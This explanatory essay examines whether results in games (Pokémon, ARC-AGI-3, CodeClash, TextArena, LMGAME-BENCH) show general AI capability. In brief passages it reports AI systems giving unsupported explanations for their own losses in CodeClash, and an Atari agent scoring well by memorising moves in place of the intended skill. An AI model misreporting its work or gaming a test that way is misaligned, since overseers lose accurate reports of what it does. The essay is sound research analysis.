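Υ(*a*) = sum over all environments *e* of 2^(−*K*(*e*)) × *V*(*a*, *e*).

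The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe, and *K*(*e*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment *e*. Simpler environments therefore count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights cannot all be equal, because equal weights for infinitely many environments would add up to infinity.

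Nobody can calculate this number, because no general method finds the shortest program. The formula also ignores computing time, so an agent that needs a thousand years per move can score as well as one that needs a second. To make the measure usable, Schaul and colleagues replaced *K*, the length of the shortest program, with the length of an actual description plus the logarithm of its running time. An environment that takes twice as long to run therefore gets half the weight. They proposed drawing games at random according to these weights and averaging the agent's results.

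François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed the other definition in 2019. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, the formula credits each task with

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

ARC Prize would call a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it could learn everything that people can learn and were no less efficient at learning it. In ARC-AGI-3, the number of actions taken stands in for experience.

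Suppose two agents reach the same high scores in 50 games, one after a million practice runs at each game and the other after an hour of practice. If researchers test both after their practice, Legg and Hutter's formula rates them equally, while Chollet's rates the second much higher.

Legg and Hutter's account supports using a large collection of fixed games, because it sums absolute scores across environments. A frozen opponent can be part of an environment, but a rating against other entrants doesn't fit the formula, because the rating weights opponents by who happened to enter. Chollet's account supports using fixed games that the agent has never seen and counting its experience from the first move. A competition can also reward fast learning, as the long rock-paper-scissors matches do, but the final rating mixes what the agent learned during the match with what it knew beforehand.

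### From a game result to an ability

The usual argument from a game result to a general capability has three premises:

1. The game requires ability X.
2. Nobody specially prepared the agent for the game.
3. Ability X carries over to other tasks.

Any of them can be false while the other two are true.

#### Does the game require the ability?

In a fixed game, an agent may score well without the ability the designers meant to test. The Atari program that memorised joystick moves got high scores without looking at the screen.

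Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers who did not help write the paper to rate each game on Game Arena from 0 to 5 on six abilities: planning, tactical reasoning, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, understanding other minds, and language. Plomecka's team combined these ratings with the models' results to give each model a skill profile. *TextArena* (2025), a collection of more than 57 text games, estimates a model's skills in a similar way, as weighted averages of its ratings in the relevant games.

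Such profiles are useful for spotting patterns, but they rest on opinions about how a good player would win, and an agent may win differently. The near-perfect strategy for limit hold'em, for example, doesn't involve reading the opponent at all, although many people would say poker is about reading opponents.

The ability needed to win a competition also depends on the opponents. A poker player can beat opponents who always call by waiting patiently for good cards and never bluffing. The program that beat KataGo was poor at Go in general. When the opponents are strong and varied, it can be safer to assume that winning requires general ability, because they may exploit shortcuts that would work in a fixed game.

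The harness can also change what a game requires. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on six games: Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Sokoban, Candy Crush, 2048 and the courtroom adventure Ace Attorney. Without a harness, 40% of the runs by models that can process images did no better than random play. With one, 86.7% of runs beat random play. In the four grid games, the harness replaced the picture with a table of objects and their positions. Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, then tests planning but little vision, although the paper lists visual perception among the skills the game requires.

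The harness also used OpenAI's o3 to write the lessons fed back to the models, and to describe the screen in Mario and Ace Attorney. A weaker model's score therefore partly reflects help from o3, which came first or joint first in five of the six games.

#### Had anyone prepared the agent?

A language model has probably read walkthroughs of any famous game. *LMGAME-BENCH* checked for this in two games. For Mario, the researchers shuffled frames from the first level and asked the models to put them in order. A few models did moderately well, but their success at this didn't match their rankings in the game. In Ace Attorney, models whose output resembled fan transcripts tended to score higher. This correlation disappeared after the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the dialogue and required the models to reason.

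Checks like these can detect some kinds of memorisation but can't rule out all of them. Held-out games are better evidence. In a competition, the equivalent is an opponent that nobody has been able to study.

### Does skill at games carry over?

The third premise is the hardest to test. One approach is to train a model on a game and see what else improves. *LMGAME-BENCH* did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using simplified versions of Sokoban and Tetris. The table gives scores on some of the tests before and after training.

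| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on each game helped with the other, and with WebShop, in which an agent shops on a simulated website. It didn't help with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores fell on BIRD, which tests how well a model writes database queries. The paper describes this as a lack of transfer, but a drop from 25.0 to 17.5 suggests the training may have done some harm.

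The model's scores on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, rose in the 1D and 2D versions but barely changed in the text version, which makes it less clear that the model learned to plan. It may have gotten better at reading layouts that resemble a game board. The tests also used the same prompt format as the training, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. The results are good evidence that practice at a game can help with other tasks, but the benefit seems limited to tasks that resemble the game in some way.

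#### Correlations

A second approach is to check whether models that do well at games also do well at other tasks. *LMGAME-BENCH* compared eight models' game results with their scores on 20 ordinary benchmarks. The models' rankings on Sokoban resembled their rankings on maths and coding, while their rankings on Ace Attorney resembled those on language. The comparison excluded Mario because its scores varied too much from run to run.

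Eight models are too few for such detailed conclusions. Five games and 20 benchmarks make 100 pairs, and with eight models, two or three of those pairs would probably show a rank correlation above 0.74 even if the games and benchmarks were unrelated. (A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Strong models also tend to do well at nearly everything, which produces correlations even between games and benchmarks that share no specific skill.

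The paper also uses a formula to predict each game's ranking of models from five groups of benchmarks. The predictions correlate with the actual results at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. The 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fitted the formula's six adjustable numbers to very few models. The paper lists 2048 among the games that depend mainly on maths and coding, even though its formula predicts the 2048 ranking poorly.

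*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses far more data, about 38,000 TextArena matches covering 57 models and 30 two-player games. It separately estimates the chance that a match ends early because a player runs out of time or keeps making invalid moves, and the chance of a win, draw or loss if the match runs to its end.

In an invented example, model A breaks the rules in half its matches and wins 80% of the rest, while model B always follows the rules and wins 45%. A wins 40% of its matches overall, so a plain win rate ranks B higher. Estimating rule-following and playing strength separately shows that A is the better player but less reliable, and a better harness might stop it from breaking the rules.

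The framework describes each model by a few skill scores and each game by how much it draws on those skills. This lets it estimate missing match results. Many are missing because 57 models form 1,596 possible pairs, and it would take almost 48,000 matches for every pair to play each of 30 games once.

The researchers also use the skill numbers to predict how well models solve maths problems. The important comparison for the third premise is between these predictions and ones based only on a model's size or release date. Newer models are usually better at both games and maths, so game results could predict maths scores even if the two shared no particular skill.

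### Pokémon alone and against rivals

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a challenge with battling and speedrunning tracks, which allow a more direct comparison of the two kinds of test. In a battle, both agents choose their moves at the same time, without knowing everything about the other's team. The speedrun covers Pokémon Emerald up to the defeat of the first gym leader, and the game keeps running while the agent thinks.

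Specialised systems won both tracks. The battling contest had separate tournaments for an older and a newer version of the rules. PA-Agent, which won the older one, is a neural network trained on records of human battles and then increasingly on battles between AI models. FoulPlay, which won the newer one, searches ahead, often ten turns or more, and infers an opponent's hidden details from clues such as the damage a move did. None of the top entrants relied on a language model to choose its moves.

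In the speedrun, six of 22 teams reached the end. The table compares some of them with people.

| Player | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | About 18 minutes | |
| Heatz, the winner | 40:13 | Scripts from a language model, then training by trial and error |
| Average human player | 1:22:05 | |
| Anthonys | 1:29:17 | Language model with a harness |

The team Heatz used a language model to split the route into subgoals and write a script for each. Neural networks then learned to imitate the scripts and improved on them through practice. Anthonys was the fastest team to use a language model throughout, and it was only slightly slower than an average person.

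Karten and colleagues conclude that specialists outperform general models, but timing accounts for part of the gap. Deepest, a team that used a language model, came fifth by time but needed only 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz. It would have won on a measure that counts actions, like that of ARC-AGI-3. Chollet's account would widen Deepest's lead over Heatz, whose networks had practised the game before the timed run. Time limits also hurt language models in the battles, where they sometimes ran out of time or had to switch to a simpler method. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with almost unlimited thinking time.

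The Battling Track also shows how organisers can test whether teams have prepared for particular opponents. Its organisers entered their own agents, publishing some and keeping others secret. Many teams finished just above the best published agent, but only a few could compete with the secret ones. Teams may have tuned their agents to the opponents they could study. However, teams that built on the published agents took 13 of the 16 places in the finals, so many may have finished near that level because they started there.

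#### What a low correlation means

Karten and colleagues also compared 16 language models' Pokémon battle ratings with their scores on 49 ordinary benchmarks. Two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in the benchmark scores but only 27% of the variation in the battle ratings. No benchmark had a rank correlation with the battle ratings above 0.77, and the average absolute correlation was 0.45. The researchers conclude that Pokémon battles measure abilities that the other benchmarks do not.

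That may be right, but the same finding weakens the third premise. If battle ratings are a poor guide to performance elsewhere, battling may depend on a general ability that none of the 49 benchmarks measures, or on something of little use outside Pokémon. The models also played through a harness, which may have suited some better than others. Researchers could take models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks but very different battle ratings, and test them on another task with hidden information and a rival, such as negotiation. If the better battlers also negotiated better, the case for a general ability would be much stronger.

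#### General models that finish the game

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps. Karten and colleagues point out that the games, harnesses and units were too different to say which result was better. In their own tests, leading models without a harness made essentially no progress in Pokémon Emerald. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in dialogue.

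Finishing such games has since become less remarkable. Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon* (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol has done the same. GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in about 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

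When a game is finished, it isn't always clear which system deserves the credit. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes Jev, which is not a language model and chooses from a list of options. Jev finished the game in under a week, but Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends, so the agent that finished the game was the two models together.

These games are old and well documented, so finishing one is weak evidence that a model can learn something new. It is better evidence that a model can pursue a goal over thousands of steps. The models that wandered in Emerald were presumably also trained on text about Pokémon, so knowledge of the game was not enough.

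Completion is also a weak basis for ranking models. Fujinuma and colleagues note that the three models that reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue on SpeedrunBench would look identical if the test recorded only completion, although the slowest took about three times as long as the fastest. A fourth model, Kimi K3, got stuck near the start.

### CodeClash: programs that compete

Most coding benchmarks are fixed tests that give a model a specific task, such as fixing a bug, and check automatically whether it succeeded. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead had language models write programs that play against each other.

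A tournament between two models has 15 rounds. In each round, both models get up to 30 turns to edit their code, and then their programs compete in one of six games. The games include poker, the tank game RoboCode, and Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. Afterwards, the models receive detailed logs. They have no access to the opponent's code, and they keep nothing from earlier rounds except what they wrote in their own files.

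The eight models formed 28 pairs, and each pair played ten tournaments in each game, for 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. Sonnet 4.5 came only fourth in poker, so even among programming contests, a win in one game didn't guarantee a win in another.

#### Weaknesses that one-off tests miss

The models handled the mechanics of programming well, and more than 85% of their commands worked. They had more trouble deciding what to change. For every model except the two Claude Sonnets, neither the logs nor the tests that the model had looked at gave a reason for its edits in more than 65% of rounds. Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported explanations for its losses in 17% of rounds overall and in 46% of rounds of BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid. It was also the only model that checked its changes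 in a majority of rounds. (GPT-5 made these judgments, and three of the researchers checked its accuracy on a sample of 100 runs.)

The models' files also became steadily messier. Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never reused most of them. This would matter to anyone maintaining the code, but a test that ends when the first solution passes can't reveal it.

Yang and colleagues also report that models rarely recover from defeat. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. They see this as a failure to rethink a bad strategy, but much of the drop could come from differences in the opponents' strength. Suppose a model always beats five of its seven opponents and always loses to the other two. It wins 71% of its rounds but never wins after a loss, however well it adapts, because all its losses are to the two stronger opponents.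 A fairer test would compare the model's results after wins and after losses against the same opponent.

In a separate experiment with Core War, three models could read the code their opponent had used in the previous round. Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 read it in only 13%, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. Access to a rival's program apparently doesn't help much unless a model can find a weakness in it.

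#### Was the competition necessary?

The models also climbed a ladder of fixed programs written by people, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, but none reached the top. The paper gives GPT-5 mini's ranks, 57th and 260th, as the best results, but this is probably a mistake, since GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating in the main contest. If first place is the strongest human program, the best results were Sonnet 4.5's 43rd place in RobotRumble and GPT-5's 201st in Core War. This reading also fits the paper's statement that the ladder rankings broadly agree with those from the main contest.

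The models failed on the ladder mostly for the same reasons as in the tournaments: they misread the logs and used untested code. This suggests that the weaknesses showed because the models had to improve their own work over many rounds, not because their opponents were also changing. A fixed test could also include many rounds. All eight models date from 2025, so the findings are better evidence of what this kind of test can reveal than of what current models can do.

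### When other agents test social ability

A common argument for competitions is that playing against others calls for social skills, such as predicting what someone else will do. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) examines when this is true and defines social intelligence as expected performance in a set of environments that contain other agents. The result therefore depends on which agents those are and whether they are allies or rivals.

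They emphasise that the mere presence of other agents doesn't make a test social. Among the properties they look for are

- action dependency: what the agent does depends on what the others do
- reward dependency: the agent's rewards depend on what the others do
- anticipation: the agent benefits from predicting the others' behaviour.

A good test also has to be reliable and separate agents of different ability.

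Tetris played by two agents on separate boards fails the first two conditions if the score is the number of lines cleared. Rock-paper-scissors fails the third against a program that throws at random, because no prediction helps, but it passes against a program with habits. Werewolf passes easily, because the result depends on how the others vote and a player who can predict their votes has an advantage.

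Even a game that meets these conditions may not show that a particular agent has social ability. A chess program predicts its opponent's replies, but this is planning rather than social ability, because the program usually assumes that every opponent will find the best move. To test for social ability, organisers could replace the opponent halfway through a match without telling the agent. An agent that had been exploiting the first opponent's habits should do worse at first and then recover, while one that plays the same way against everyone would not need to learn the new opponent's habits.

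An agent's other abilities can also make its social ability hard to measure. An agent may lose at simulated football because it controls the ball badly, even if it understands its teammates perfectly. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore want environments that require little besides social ability, or in which researchers can adjust how much social ability the agent needs.

Choosing the other agents is also difficult, because a demanding social test requires socially capable opponents and partners, but the organisers need a social test to identify them. One proposed solution is to test agents against a first group, put the best performers in the next group, and repeat. This resembles a competition whose pool improves over time, and it can favour agents that are good only against each other.

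Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also point out that in tests based on Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment drawn at random will almost never contain anything like social behaviour. Unless the designers deliberately add other agents, an agent could therefore score highly even if it is very bad at interacting with others.

### Can AI play a game it has never seen?

Julian Togelius, one of the three researchers who proposed the general games test in 2011, made a more pessimistic argument in a 2026 paper with colleagues. They argue that AI's famous victories came from systems each tuned to a single game, and that no current method can learn an unfamiliar game as people do. NYU Tandon summarises the paper in *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*.

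They consider three methods:

- Agents that learn by trial and error need millions or billions of plays. They can then fail if someone merely changes the colours or moves objects on the screen.
- Programs that plan ahead need a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern video games can't provide.
- Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at familiar ones often depend on a harness made for that game. Togelius and colleagues think the likely reason is that the models learned from text and not from sequences of game situations and actions.

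Under one proposal, a general game player should be able to learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, with no earlier exposure to it. On this view, an AI that can't is unlikely to cope with the real world, which is less predictable than a game.

Early results on ARC-AGI-3 supported the point about language models. In the spring of 2026, the leading models scored below 1% in ARC Prize's tests. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% scandalous for a model so good at other things. Eight weeks later, GPT-6 Astra did far better even in the minimal harness, and came close to 100% when it could keep its reasoning.

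Astra also learned the games efficiently, using on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games, because it might need far more exploration. ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

These results refute the claim that language models can't play unfamiliar games, at least for short, turn-based puzzles. They also answer much of the objection about harnesses, since neither harness contained tools for particular games. But they don't meet the standard that Togelius and colleagues set. Human testers typically attempted about nine ARC-AGI-3 games in 90 minutes, so these games don't take tens of hours to learn. Nothing on the board moves while the agent thinks, and the same actions always have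 the same effects. Astra's success at Portal doesn't meet that standard either, because Portal came out in 2007 and many guides to it are online. A better test would give a general model a long video game on the day the game is released, before anyone has published a guide, and compare the model's progress with that of new human players.

Success at new games would still not establish the third premise. Failure to learn a new game may be good evidence that an AI can't handle the real world, but learning one doesn't show that it can. ARC Prize similarly counts Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life.

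The critic Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, was impressed that Astra's notes described the games' objects and rules in a compact code of its own. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question". He expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He published the post on the same day as the results and described it as very tentative.

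ARC-AGI-3 can't settle whether Astra is robust, because nobody chose the benchmark's games to expose one particular model's weaknesses. KataGo also looked extremely strong until researchers trained an opponent to beat it. Researchers could test Astra in a similar way by changing the colours, layouts and rules of games it has solved, and searching for versions that people can still finish but Astra can't. If a long search by several teams found few such versions, that would be better evidence of robustness than another score near 100%.
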